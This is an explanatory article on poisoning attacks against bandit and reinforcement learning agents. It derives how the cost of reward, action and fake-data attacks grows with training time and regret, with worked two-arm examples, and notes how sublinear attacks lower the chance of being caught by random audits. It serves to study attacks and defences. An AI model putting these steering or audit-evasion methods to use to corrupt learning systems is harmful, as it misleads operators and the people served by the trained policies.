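# How the cost of poisoning a learning agent grows with training time

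## Learning agents, regret and rates of growth

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent, or learner) chooses an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Such learners pick news articles and advertisements for websites, and researchers have worked on versions that drive vehicles or assign patients to treatments. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the rewards, the actions or the stored records from which the program learns, so that it adopts the behaviour they want. How much tampering this takes depends on how long training lasts. In some settings, the total tampering required grows far more slowly than training time, and the altered share of the training shrinks towards zero. In others, the attacker must keep tampering at a constant rate for as long as training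 goes on. The difference depends partly on the environment and partly on the learner's regret.

### The bandit and the two-arm example

The simplest problem of this type is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out differently. In the standard version, as Slivkins describes it in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the learner has K arms and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. The learner does not know these distributions and sees only the reward from the arm it picks. It therefore has to pick an arm to learn about it, and it gives up reward each time it picks a poor one.

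Suppose a bandit has two arms, where arm A gives an average reward of 0.7 and arm B gives 0.5. The arms could be two treatments that help 70 and 50 patients in 100, with a reward of 1 for each patient who improves and 0 for each who does not. Without interference, a competent learner ends up choosing A nearly all the time, but an attacker may want it to choose B. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) analyses attacks that steer a learner towards an arm that is not the best one.

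### Regret

Regret is the reward a learner loses by not having chosen the best arm from the start. Write m for the mean reward of the best arm and μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a. If the learner chooses arms a₁, a₂ and so on up to round T, its regret is

R(T) = T·m − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

In the two-arm example, choosing A adds nothing to the regret and choosing B adds 0.2, so the number of B choices is the regret divided by 0.2. A learner with a regret of 1,000 after a million rounds chose B 5,000 times, or in 0.5% of the rounds.

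The same accounting works with more arms. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, write expected regret as a sum over the inferior arms: each arm's gap (how far its mean falls short of the best) times the expected number of times the learner chooses it. If the best arm leads the runner-up by g, every inferior choice adds at least g to the regret, and so

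number of inferior choices ≤ R(T)/g

Much of the theory of low-cost attacks relies on this inequality. It doesn't specify when the inferior choices happen, and its limit on their number loosens as the lead shrinks. With a lead of 0.002 instead of 0.2, the same regret of 1,000 would allow up to 500,000 inferior choices, half of the million rounds.

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, call regret sublinear when its expected value divided by T tends to zero as T grows. A learner with this property is called a no-regret learner. Dividing both sides of the inequality by T shows that the share of inferior choices also tends to zero. Despite the name, a no-regret learner's total regret usually keeps rising forever, and the learner never entirely stops trying arm B.

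### Growth rates

Theorists describe both regret and the cost of attacks in a notation that keeps the rate of growth and drops the constants. For large T, a quantity is O(f(T)) if it stays below some constant times f(T), Ω(f(T)) if it stays above some positive constant times f(T), and Θ(f(T)) if both hold. A quantity is o(T), or "sublinear", if its ratio to T tends to zero, which is a stricter condition than O(T). The table gives five common rates at three lengths of training, with each as a share of T. Logarithms are natural.

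| Rate | T = 10⁴ | T = 10⁶ | T = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| log T | 9.2 (0.092%) | 13.8 (0.0014%) | 18.4 (0.000018%) |
| √T | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 (0.01%) |
| T^(2/3) | 464 (4.6%) | 10,000 (1%) | 215,443 (0.22%) |
| T^(3/4) | 1,000 (10%) | 31,623 (3.2%) | 1,000,000 (1%) |
| T | 10,000 (100%) | 1,000,000 (100%) | 100,000,000 (100%) |

All the rates above the last row are sublinear, but T^(3/4) is still a million at the largest T. The constants omitted from these rates can matter just as much. The bound of 200 log T in the two-arm example below stays above √T until training passes roughly ten million rounds. A logarithmic rate therefore guarantees a small share eventually, but it may guarantee very little for a short training run.

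### Two standard learners

The greedy rule, which tries each arm once and then always chooses the one with the higher average so far, has linear regret. In the two-treatment version of the example, the first patient on A fails to improve with probability 0.3, and the first patient on B improves with probability 0.5. Both happen in 15% of runs. A's average is then 0 and B's always stays above 0, so the learner never chooses A again. Foster and Rakhlin attribute this type of failure to missing feedback. If every round revealed the rewards of all the arms, A's average would recover and the greedy rule would work.

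A learner therefore has to explore on purpose. The epsilon-greedy rule does this by chance. In round t it chooses a random arm with probability ε, and otherwise the arm with the best average. If ε stays fixed at 0.1, B comes up in about 5% of rounds for ever, and regret grows in proportion to T. The remedy is to let ε shrink as training goes on. Slivkins gives the schedule

εₜ = (K log t / t)^(1/3)

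and with it regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. In the two-arm example this makes for about 44,000 exploratory rounds in the first million, half of which go to B. A faster decay, in proportion to 1/t, can bring regret down to a logarithm, as Auer and colleagues proved, but whoever sets the schedule has to know in advance a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the rest. In their simulations of 100,000 plays, a well-tuned epsilon-greedy rule was nearly always the best performer, and a badly tuned one deteriorated quickly.

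The second learner, upper confidence bound or UCB, directs its exploration at the arms it knows least about. The version by Auer and colleagues, UCB1, chooses in each round the arm with the highest score, where

score of an arm = its average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

and n is the number of times the learner has tried that arm. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried arms. In round one million it adds 0.53 to an arm with 100 tries and 0.053 to an arm with 10,000. An arm can thus win a round because it has paid well or because the learner has seen little of it, and in the second case the new try shrinks the bonus.

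The bonus is wide enough that an arm's average almost never strays from its true mean by more than the bonus. When neither average does, A's score is at least 0.7 and B's is at most 0.5 plus twice B's bonus. B can then win only while its bonus is 0.1 or more, so only while n is at most 200 ln t. The theorem of Auer and colleagues adds a small constant for the rare exceptions and caps the expected number of B choices at about 1,850 in ten thousand rounds (18%), 2,770 in a million (0.28%) and 3,690 in a hundred million (0.0037%).

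The cap is loose because it has to cover every possible pair of reward distributions with these means. There is also a floor. Auer and colleagues recount a 1985 result by Lai and Robbins, which shows that the number of times a learner tries an inferior arm must grow at least logarithmically if the learner is to do well across a whole family of problems. For arms that pay 0 or 1 with means of 0.7 and 0.5, the floor is about 11.5 ln T, or about 160 tries in a million rounds. So a good learner never stops trying B altogether, and logarithmic growth is the slowest rate it can achieve.

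The literature also contains regret bounds of order √T for the same algorithm. *Stochastic bandits*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin, gives both bounds. The logarithmic bound holds for a fixed bandit, and its constant grows without limit as the gap between the arms approaches zero. The other bound, of order √(KT log T), holds for every bandit at once, including those whose gaps are so small that T rounds are barely enough to tell the arms apart. Foster and Rakhlin show that there is a lower bound here too, because for any algorithm some bandit forces a regret of Ω(√(KT)). The gap in the two-arm example is fixed at 0.2, so the logarithmic rate is the relevant one.

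These guarantees do not require fully independent rewards. Auer and colleagues note that UCB1's bound holds as long as each arm's expected reward stays the same whatever happened before. An attacker who shifts an arm's rewards by a constant, while keeping them between 0 and 1, does not violate this condition.

### Tasks with several steps

In a Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in a bandit, the learner's actions can affect its later options. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) uses the episodic form for its analysis, in which training consists of many episodes of H steps each. At every step the learner observes a state and takes an action, and the state and action together determine the average reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each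 action, for every state and step. A bandit is the special case of an episodic MDP with one state and one step.

Two functions describe how good a position is. The value function Vₕ(s) is the total reward a policy can expect from step h to the end of the episode if it is in state s. The Q-function Qₕ(s, a) is the same total for a learner that first takes action a and only then follows the policy. For the best policy the two are linked:

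Qₕ(s, a) = average reward of a in s + average of Vₕ₊₁ over the possible next states

and Vₕ(s) is the largest Qₕ(s, a) among the available actions. Since nothing remains to earn after step H, one can compute both by working backwards from the end.

Suppose an episode has two steps. In the first state, going left gives a reward of 0.6 and leads to a state where the best action gives 0.2. Going right gives 0.1 and leads to a state where the best action gives 0.9. The Q-values are 0.8 for left and 1.0 for right, so right is the better action, even though its immediate reward is smaller. If an attacker lowers the 0.9 reward to 0.6, left becomes the better choice in the first state even though no reward there has changed, an effect that an attacker can't produce in a bandit problem.

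In episodic reinforcement learning, regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the learner followed, summed over episodes. T counts episodes in some papers and steps in others, which differ by a factor of H, the number of steps per episode. The inequality for inferior choices also applies in this setting. By a standard result that Foster and Rakhlin call the performance difference lemma, the regret in an episode equals the expected sum, over the learner's steps, of the gap in Q-value between the best action and the action taken. If this gap is at least g for every wrong action, the expected number of wrong steps is at most R(T)/g.

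Low regret is harder to achieve in MDPs than in bandits. Foster and Rakhlin give the example of a combination lock, a chain of H states with two actions in each, one that moves along the chain and one that leads to a dead end. The only reward is at the end of the chain. A learner that explores at random finds it with probability 1 in 2^H, which for 20 steps is about once in a million episodes. Versions of UCB for MDPs avoid this problem, and their regret grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps. The policy gradient methods that dominate deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks do the learning, have weaker guarantees. According to Foster and Rakhlin, existing guarantees for these methods assume that the training data already cover the relevant states. An argument that starts from low regret is therefore better supported for bandits and small MDPs than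 for neural networks.

### Where an adversary can stand

While a learner trains by interaction, an adversary can sit between it and the environment. Theorists have most often studied attacks on the reward channel, where the adversary changes the environment's reward before the learner updates on it. Jun and colleagues explain how this could happen in practice. Large recommendation systems select arms, collect rewards and update their policies in separate modules, and someone could interfere when the system matches a reward to its arm or sends the pair to the learning module. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an untrusted simulator, and also lists attacks that change the state before the agent observes it or the action before the environment carries it out.

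Liu and Lai study action poisoning, in which the adversary replaces the action the learner chose, using the braking force of an automated car as an example. The learner receives a genuine reward, but for an action it didn't choose. In the two-arm example, if the learner picks A and the adversary submits B, the environment returns an average reward of 0.5, which the learner records under A. A more powerful adversary can alter the environment itself, for instance by changing the probabilities of moving between states. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists such attacks on the dynamics among the established types, alongside the poisoning of rewards, actions and batches of data.

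Batches matter because many learners never interact with an environment. In offline reinforcement learning, the program trains on a fixed set of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. An adversary may corrupt the data collection, and with it whole episodes, or may edit single records afterwards. Neither requires a break-in if developers train on data that anyone can contribute. For this reason, *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models the attacker as a malicious provider or processor of data. Such an attacker acts before the learner makes any choices and cannot respond to them. Because the learner does not explore, regret over rounds has no direct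 role, and the natural measure of training length is the number of records rather than rounds.

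## What counts as attack cost, success and an impractical attack

Lowering a reward, swapping an action and inserting a fake record are different interventions, and researchers count them in different units. A result such as "logarithmic cost" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted and what they required of the attack.

### Measures of cost

The most common measure is the summed size of the reward changes. Jun and colleagues take the absolute difference in each round between the reward the environment produced and the reward the learner saw, and add these differences over all of training:

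cost = Σ |reward produced − reward observed|

In a task with several steps, the sum runs over every step of every episode. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, also count the rounds in which the attacker changed the reward by any amount. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no change exceeds 1, so the summed change is never larger than the count. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, the two are equal. Without limits on rewards, the two can differ greatly. In a simulation by Jun and colleagues, an attacked UCB learner chose the non-target arm only twice in ten million rounds. Their attack skips each arm's first try, so the attacker changed at most one reward, by enough that the learner didn't choose that arm again during the run.

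For action poisoning, Liu and Lai count the steps at which the environment receives a different action from the one the learner chose. For attackers who change both actions and rewards, *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023), which studies several agents learning at the same time, adds the number of changed actions to the summed reward change. The table applies these measures to single interventions in the two-arm example, where the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. In each row the learner has picked A.

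| Intervention | Rewards changed | Summed reward change | Actions changed | Mixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut A's reward from 0.7 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Submit B instead of A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Submit B instead of A and cut its reward from 0.5 to 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Assigning an action a cost of 1 is a convention. Submitting B lowers the learner's average reward for A by 0.2, and cutting the reward directly would have the same effect at a cost of 0.2, a fifth as much. Constant factors like this don't affect how fast the attack cost grows, but they do affect comparisons of total cost.

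When an attacker can only add fake records, each record adds to the attack cost. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) reports both the number of fake records and the summed distance between each fake reward and the true mean of its arm. A fake reward of 0 for arm A, whose true mean is 0.7, adds 1 to the number of records and 0.7 to the summed distance.

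Work on robust learners often uses another budget, which Niss and Tewari (2019) describe in *What You See May Not Be What You Get* as the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, summed over rounds. It includes changes to arms that the learner doesn't pick. Suppose an attacker lowers A by 0.3 in every round of a million. On this measure the cost is 300,000, even if the learner picks A only a few thousand times. If the attacker saw each choice first and only changes to observed rewards counted, the cost would be perhaps one or two thousand. According to *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a budget of order √T can be enough to force linear regret when the attacker sees the learner's choice, while an attacker who has to commit beforehand needs a budget of order T.

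Even the two simplest measures of attack cost can rank two attacks in opposite order. For example, the epsilon-greedy learner with the slowly shrinking exploration rate tries each arm about 22,000 times by chance in its first million rounds. Suppose A's rewards are ratings between 0.6 and 0.8. A shaving attack subtracts 0.3 from every reward from A, while a zeroing attack sets a random half of A's rewards to 0. The attacks lower A's average reward to 0.4 and 0.35, respectively. Both make A look worse than B, so the learner picks A almost only when it explores.

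| Attack | Rewards changed | Summed reward change |
|---|---|---|
| Shaving | 22,000 | 6,600 |
| Zeroing | 11,000 | 7,700 |

Shaving has the lower attack cost when measured by size, but zeroing does when measured by count. The ranking also depends on the learner. UCB1 tries an arm less often when its observed rewards are lower, and its regret theorem limits the number of times it tries arm A to about 11,060 under shaving and 4,920 under zeroing. Zeroing has the lower cost on both measures if we calculate cost from those limits.

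### Success

Jun and colleagues call an attack successful if the learner picks the target arm in T − o(T) rounds, either in expectation or with high probability. The share of rounds spent on the target then tends to 1. Liu and Lai define the attack loss as the number of rounds in which the learner does not follow the target policy. Jun and colleagues' condition is therefore equivalent to an attack loss of o(T).

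This definition does not include cost. Liu and Lai (2023) therefore call an attack "successful" if its loss is o(T), and "efficient and successful" if its cost is also o(T). Zeng and colleagues call an attack "successful" only if its cost is sublinear. They also count only genuine rounds towards the target, because a fake record for the target arm does not show that the learner chose it.

Sometimes the attacker has no particular target policy and wants to maximise a reward of their own, such as the harm to one agent. For this case, Liu and Lai define the loss as the attacker's regret, which is the reward the attacker misses because the learner does not follow the policy that is best for the attacker. This regret is at most H times the ordinary loss, where H is the number of steps per episode.

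Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use the same conditions to classify environments. They call an environment attackable for a given target if, against any no-regret learner, some attack of cost o(T) makes the learner follow the target in T − o(T) episodes. Only states that the target policy can reach matter for this test. They call an environment intrinsically robust if success requires a budget that grows linearly with T even against a standard learner with no defences. Their T counts episodes, whereas Liu and Lai count steps. If the episode length H is fixed, a cost that is sublinear in one is sublinear in the other, but the rate of changes per episode is higher than the rate per step. For example, 10,000 changes in 100,000 episodes of ten steps are one change for every ten episodes, or 1% of the steps.

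Some attackers only want the learner to do badly. Rangi and colleagues count an attack on a bandit as successful when it forces regret of order T, whichever arms the learner ends up choosing. An attack that makes the learner settle on an inferior target arm always does this. In the two-arm example, a learner that settles on B loses nearly 200,000 in reward over a million rounds. A lower bound on the cost of forcing linear regret therefore also applies to every attack that installs an inferior arm. But regret can be linear even if the learner mostly chooses A. If it picks B in every tenth round and A in the rest, its regret is 0.02 per round, so a low-cost attack that forces linear regret may not help an attacker who needs the learner to settle on a specific arm.

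*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets a condition between these two, requiring the target policy to have the highest value in every state under the altered feedback. But its theorem on the learner's resulting behavior guarantees only that the learner takes the target action in Ω(T) steps, which could be any constant share of training.

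In their 2021 paper, Rangi and colleagues define a successful attack as one that causes linear regret, and they compute regret from the true rewards. Niss and Tewari also argue for using true rewards. Suppose the best arm's average reward is 0.7 and B's is 0.5, but an attacker raises B's reward so that the learner sees an average of 0.8. If regret is computed from the rewards the learner sees, playing B beats the best arm by 0.1 per round and regret is negative, even though the learner actually loses 0.2 per round.

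### Two attacks with linear cost

Jun and colleagues reject the obvious way to promote B, which is to raise its reward. In the two-arm example, adding 0.3 to every reward from B lifts its average to 0.8, which is 0.1 above A's. The learner then picks B in almost every round, and each pick adds 0.3 to the attack cost. The attacker can instead subtract 0.3 from A's reward whenever the learner picks A, which also leaves B ahead by 0.1. Against UCB1, the costs of the two attacks compare as follows.

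| Attack | T = 10⁶ | T = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Push B up by 0.3 | at least 296,000 | about 30,000,000 |
| Drag A down by 0.3 | at most 3,320 | at most 4,430 |

Jun and colleagues saw the same contrast in simulations of 10,000 rounds. The attack cost grew linearly with the number of rounds when the attacker raised the target arm's rewards, but only logarithmically when the attacker lowered the other arm's rewards.

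If the attacker boosts B's rewards for a while and then stops, B's average falls as genuine rewards of 0.5 come in, because the learner averages over its whole history. After 600,000 rounds boosted to 0.8, 300,000 genuine rounds bring B's average down to A's 0.7, and the learner then starts going back to A. To keep B's average at 0.7 or more until the end, the boosts have to add up to at least 0.2 for every round in which the learner picks B. Good timing can reduce the attack cost from 0.3 to 0.2 per round, but the total still grows linearly with the number of rounds in which the learner picks B.

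The problem is general because a successful attack makes the target the learner's most frequent choice, so any change to the target's own rewards recurs at a constant rate. Attackers in the theoretical literature therefore usually do not intervene when the learner chooses the target, a rule that Rangi and colleagues (2022) call crucial for sublinear cost. If an attacker follows this rule and no single intervention costs more than 1, the total cost cannot exceed the attack loss, so sublinear loss implies sublinear cost.

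The exchange attack, which Liu and Lai describe as an intuitive first idea for action poisoning, breaks the rule. Whenever the learner picks the best action or the target action, the attacker submits the other one. Other actions go through unchanged. The target then looks best to the learner, so any no-regret learner comes to follow it and the loss is sublinear. But the attacker has to swap the action each time the learner picks the target, so the cost can grow in proportion to T. With only two arms, the attacker swaps the action in every round, so the cost over a million rounds is exactly a million.

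Liu and Lai point out a second drawback: the attack doesn't lower the learner's expected reward. If the arms are treatments, the learner prescribes B but nearly every patient receives A. The attack is still successful by the definition above, since loss depends on what the learner chose, not what the environment carried out. The harm would come later, if someone deployed the trained policy without the attacker changing its choices and patients started to receive B.

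### The case against linear cost

Theorists treat an attack as a failure if its cost grows in proportion to the training time T, because the share of training data it corrupts never shrinks. The attacker also needs access for as long as training lasts, and each further intervention is another chance of being discovered.

Suppose an operator audits one random round in 10,000 and recognises any altered reward in the rounds audited. Over a million rounds, the push-up attack alters about 989,000 rewards, and the audit catches 99 of them on average. The drag-down attack alters at most 11,060 and has at least a 33% chance of escaping detection. After a hundred million rounds, the audit catches about 10,000 of the push-up attack's alterations on average, while the drag-down attack still has at least a 23% chance of escaping detection. These odds would change if the operator ran statistical tests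 on the whole record.

Sublinear cost means the attacker acts less often, which limits exposure, but it may not reduce the access the attacker needs. A good learner keeps trying every arm, so an attacker who makes A look worse must be able to act throughout training, in rounds that nobody can predict exactly. Zeng and colleagues consider such permanent control of the channel unrealistic. They note that on a restaurant platform, nobody can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers, and even adding fake users in every round would exhaust the attacker's resources or attract attention.

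There is also a theoretical reason not to count attacks with linear budgets as successful. Rangi and colleagues recall that no bandit algorithm withstands an attacker who can contaminate the rewards enough. Someone who may alter every reward can set A's to 0 and B's to 1, and any learner that responds to rewards will choose B. If linear budgets counted, almost every bandit algorithm would be attackable, and the term would not separate vulnerable algorithms from robust ones.

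### When a constant share is affordable

A linear attack may still be practical. An employee of the platform, or a group that controls a fixed share of its accounts, may find it as easy to alter 1% of the feedback in the tenth year as in the first. *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan, Ji and colleagues, 2020) makes this kind of assumption. Its adversary attacks with a fixed probability in each round, so the number of attacks grows linearly with T, and there is no limit on the size of each change. In the two-arm example, subtracting 30 from 1% of A's rewards would lower A's average by 0.3.

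Niss and Tewari let the adversary corrupt up to a fixed share of each arm's rewards at any time. Besides malicious attacks, they have in mind ordinary sources of bad data, such as software that clicks on advertisements to hide a user's interests, or people who answer carelessly. Studies they cite found that 2% to 30% of participants on Amazon's crowd-work platform, MTurk, gave low-quality responses, even after screening for fraud. In surveys generally, careless answers most often make up 8% to 12% of responses.

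A share of this size could be enough to steer the two-treatment learner if an attacker chose which results to falsify. With rewards of 0 or 1, falsifying a share ε of each arm's results can lower A's average to 0.7 − ε and raise B's to 0.5 + ε, so B overtakes A once ε exceeds 10%. At 12%, the attacker alters about 120,000 results in a million rounds, and this number grows linearly with the number of rounds. The drag-down attack, which is sublinear, alters at most 0.33% of all results, but these make up 30% of the learner's results for A. A rule that no arm may have more than 12% false results would therefore permit the linear attack and exclude the drag-down attack. Because the drag-down attack concentrates its false results in A, an auditor who samples each arm separately would have a much better chance of finding them than one who samples from the whole training record.

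### When a sublinear bound exceeds the length of training

Under the drag-down attack, UCB1 tries A at most roughly 800 ln T times in T rounds. This cap is larger than T until training reaches about 7,100 rounds. Niss and Tewari describe an experiment in which a bandit algorithm chose explanations of mathematics problems using ratings from 150 people. For a run of 150 rounds, the cap is about 4,000, so it places no limit on how often UCB1 tries A.

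In tasks with several steps the constants can be far larger. Liu and Lai prove a bound for an attacker who has to learn the environment while attacking. One part of it depends on the learner's regret. The other is

307 · S · A · H⁴ · log(2SAT/p) / Δ²

where S is the number of states, A here is the number of actions and T counts steps. Δ is the smallest difference, over all states and steps, between the value of following the target and the value of taking the worst action first. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4p.

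Their main simulation has 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps, and runs for a billion episodes, so T is 10¹⁰. Average rewards range from 0.2 to 0.8, and no further reward follows the last step of an episode, so Δ cannot exceed 0.6. This calculation uses that most favourable value and p = 0.01, for a guarantee of 96%. The product 307 · S · A · H⁴ is 153.5 million, the logarithm is 32.2 and Δ² is 0.36, so the term comes to 13.7 billion changed actions in a run of 10 billion steps.

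The next table gives the term as a multiple of T for this gap and for a gap of 0.15, the spacing between neighbouring reward levels in the simulation.

| Gap Δ | T = 10⁸ | T = 10¹⁰ | T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 118 | 1.4 | 0.016 |
| 0.15 | 1,885 | 22 | 0.25 |

An attacker can't change more than T actions, so any entry above 1 guarantees nothing. With the larger gap, the term falls below T only after about 14 billion steps, and below 1% of T after about 1.6 trillion. In the simulation, the attack's cost was far below the bound and grew in proportion to log T over the same 10 billion steps. Liu and Lai expect that sharper concentration inequalities could tighten the bound. The theorem establishes how the cost grows in the long run, but the simulation is the better guide to the cost at a realistic T.

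## Why a learner with low regret can be steered at low cost

Dragging down arm A is cheap because a good learner soon stops picking an arm that looks worse, and the attacker pays only when the learner picks it. The same reasoning works against any no-regret learner if three premises hold:

1. Without touching the target's own rewards, the attacker can make every other arm look worse than the target by at least a margin g.
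2. The learner's regret bound R(T) holds in the environment as the attacker has altered it.
3. No intervention costs more than B.

The expected attack cost is then at most B · R(T)/g.

### The proof for a bandit

After the attacker's changes, the target's mean reward exceeds that of every other arm by at least g, so the target is the best arm in the altered environment. If N is the number of times the learner picks another arm, the inequality for inferior choices gives

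E[N] ≤ (expected regret in the altered environment)/g ≤ R(T)/g

The attacker does nothing when the learner picks the target and pays at most B for each of the other N picks, which gives

expected attack cost ≤ B · E[N] ≤ B · R(T)/g

The attack loss is N itself. Both the cost and the loss are therefore sublinear in T if B and g stay fixed while R(T) grows more slowly than T. Jun and colleagues state this explicitly for learners with logarithmic regret. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) proves it for every learner whose regret is of order T^α, where 1/2 ≤ α < 1.

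The regret in this proof is based on the altered rewards, not the true ones. If a learner under the drag-down attack picks A 10,000 times in a million rounds, its regret is 1,000 by the altered rewards and 198,000 by the true averages.

A bandit learner's regret guarantee still holds under the attack because the learner sees only the reward of the arm it picks. Ma and Zhou point out that if the attacker fixes the altered rewards in advance, running an algorithm under attack is equivalent to running it in an environment that really has those rewards. The learner therefore cannot distinguish the drag-down attack from a genuine choice between arms of 0.4 and 0.5, and any theorem about such arms also applies under the attack.

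The low cost depends on the learner seeing only the reward of the arm it picks. If it saw both arms' rewards in every round, the attacker would have to lower A's reward even in rounds when the learner picked B, and the cost would grow linearly with the number of rounds.

### The oracle attack and the constant attack

The simplest way to create the margin is Jun and colleagues' oracle attack, which assumes the attacker knows every arm's true mean. When the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker cuts the reward by that arm's lead over the target plus a small extra amount ε. Every other arm then looks worse than the target by at least ε. In the two-arm example with ε = 0.1, the cut is 0.3, so the drag-down attack is an oracle attack. Against a learner with logarithmic regret, the expected cost is of order log T times the sum of the cuts across arms.

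The constant attack subtracts the same amount from every arm except the target. Jun and colleagues prove that it succeeds only if this amount exceeds the largest gap, meaning the best arm's lead over the target. Suppose a third arm, C, has a mean of 0.55. The oracle attack cuts A by 0.3 and C by 0.15. A constant cut of 0.3 also works, but it subtracts twice as much from C as the oracle attack does. A constant cut of 0.15 leaves A at 0.55, still ahead of B's 0.5. The learner then settles on A, even though the attacker subtracts 0.15 in nearly every round, or about 150,000 over a million rounds. At a cut of exactly 0.2, A and B tie, so a regret bound does not imply that the learner will prefer either.

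Underestimating the gap thus turns a logarithmic cost into a linear one. Jun and colleagues consider the oracle attack impractical because attackers almost never know the true means. However, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) shows that an attacker who estimates the gaps during training can still keep off-target picks logarithmic. If rewards have a known lowest value, the attacker can also do without the true means by lowering every other arm's reward to that value, as Ma and Zhou do.

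### The two-arm example in numbers

Suppose the learner's regret is at most √T. The table gives the resulting limits for a cut of 0.3, which leaves a margin of 0.1, and a cut of 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.3.

| T | Regret bound | Interventions, cut of 0.3 | Cost, cut of 0.3 | Interventions, cut of 0.5 | Cost, cut of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 100 | 1,000 (10%) | 300 | 333 (3.3%) | 167 |
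| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 10,000 (1%) | 3,000 | 3,333 (0.33%) | 1,667 |
| 10⁸ | 10,000 | 100,000 (0.1%) | 30,000 | 33,333 (0.033%) | 16,667 |

Training a hundred times longer raises each limit tenfold, so the share of rounds in which the attacker intervenes falls by a factor of ten.

The larger cut has a lower total cost, even though it costs more each time. For a cut of size c, the limit on cost is R(T) · c/(c − 0.2). At a million rounds, the limit is 21,000 for a cut of 0.21, which barely puts B ahead, and 1,400 for a cut of 0.7, which brings A's average down to zero. An attacker who wants a low total cost therefore has a reason to make A look much worse than B, even though this may be easier to notice in any single round.

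A large cut helps the attacker even more against many learners, because their regret also shrinks as the margin grows. UCB1's regret bound is roughly 8 ln T divided by the margin, so the bound on its off-target picks is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. Over a million rounds, raising the cut from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the upper bound on the attack's cost from about 3,320 to about 620.

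If rewards can only be 0 or 1, the attacker can't subtract 0.3 from a reward, but can lower A's mean from 0.7 to 0.4 by turning three in seven of A's successes into failures. Each change costs 1, so the expected cost is 0.3 each time the learner picks A. The proof still works if B is the expected cost of an off-target pick.

### Faster learners are cheaper to steer

The limit on cost is proportional to R(T), so it falls as the learner's regret bound improves. For a cut of 0.3 at a million rounds, the limit would be 30,000 with regret of T^(2/3) and 3,000 with regret of √T. Ma and Zhou note that their attack costs less and becomes more effective as the learner's regret rate improves.

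To keep regret low, a learner must soon stop checking arms that look inferior. Each time it checks A, the attacker has to suppress a genuine reward that averages 0.7. A learner that checks A less often therefore leaves the attacker with fewer rewards to suppress.

A designer can't remove this weakness without accepting higher regret when there is no attacker. For the drag-down attack to cost at least 100,000 over a million rounds, the learner would have to pick A about 333,000 times while A looked worse by 0.1. Since it can't distinguish the attack from an unattacked environment with means of 0.4 and 0.5, it would pick the worse arm just as often there, for a regret of about 33,000.

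Ma and Zhou tested the argument on Exp3, a randomised algorithm with regret of order √T even when rewards follow no fixed distribution. The learner chose between two arms, one that always gave a reward of 1 and a target that always gave 0.5. The attacker lowered the better arm's reward to 0 each time the learner picked it. Without an attack, Exp3 picked the target in 1.5% of a million rounds. Under attack, the averages over ten runs were as follows.

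| T | Rounds on the target | Total cost | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 81.5% | 185 | 0.19 |
| 10⁴ | 91.3% | 872 | 0.09 |
| 10⁵ | 96.3% | 3,670 | 0.04 |
| 10⁶ | 98.5% | 14,500 | 0.01 |

Over this range, the cost grows more slowly than T but somewhat faster than √T. A tenfold increase in T multiplies √T by about 3.2. The first tenfold increase in the table multiplied the cost by 4.7 and the last by about 4.0, so the growth was slowing towards the predicted rate.

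### What changes with several steps

In a task with several steps, the margin is a difference in Q-values, and it must hold at every state and step that the target policy can reach. In the earlier two-step episode, lowering the 0.9 reward to 0.6 reduces the value of going right to 0.7, below the 0.8 for going left, provided that no other action in the right-hand state gives a reward above 0.6. Each episode in which the learner goes right adds 0.1 to the regret and 0.3 to the attack cost. These figures match those for the smaller cut in the two-arm example, so the same limits apply, with T as the number of episodes.

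The attacker in this example intervenes one step after the learner's wrong turn, in a state that the target policy never visits. The attack by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also alters the reward in such states, as well as whenever the learner takes a non-target action. After one wrong turn, the attacker may have to intervene at every remaining step of the episode, so the episode can cost up to H · B, and the limit on total cost becomes H · B · R(T)/g.

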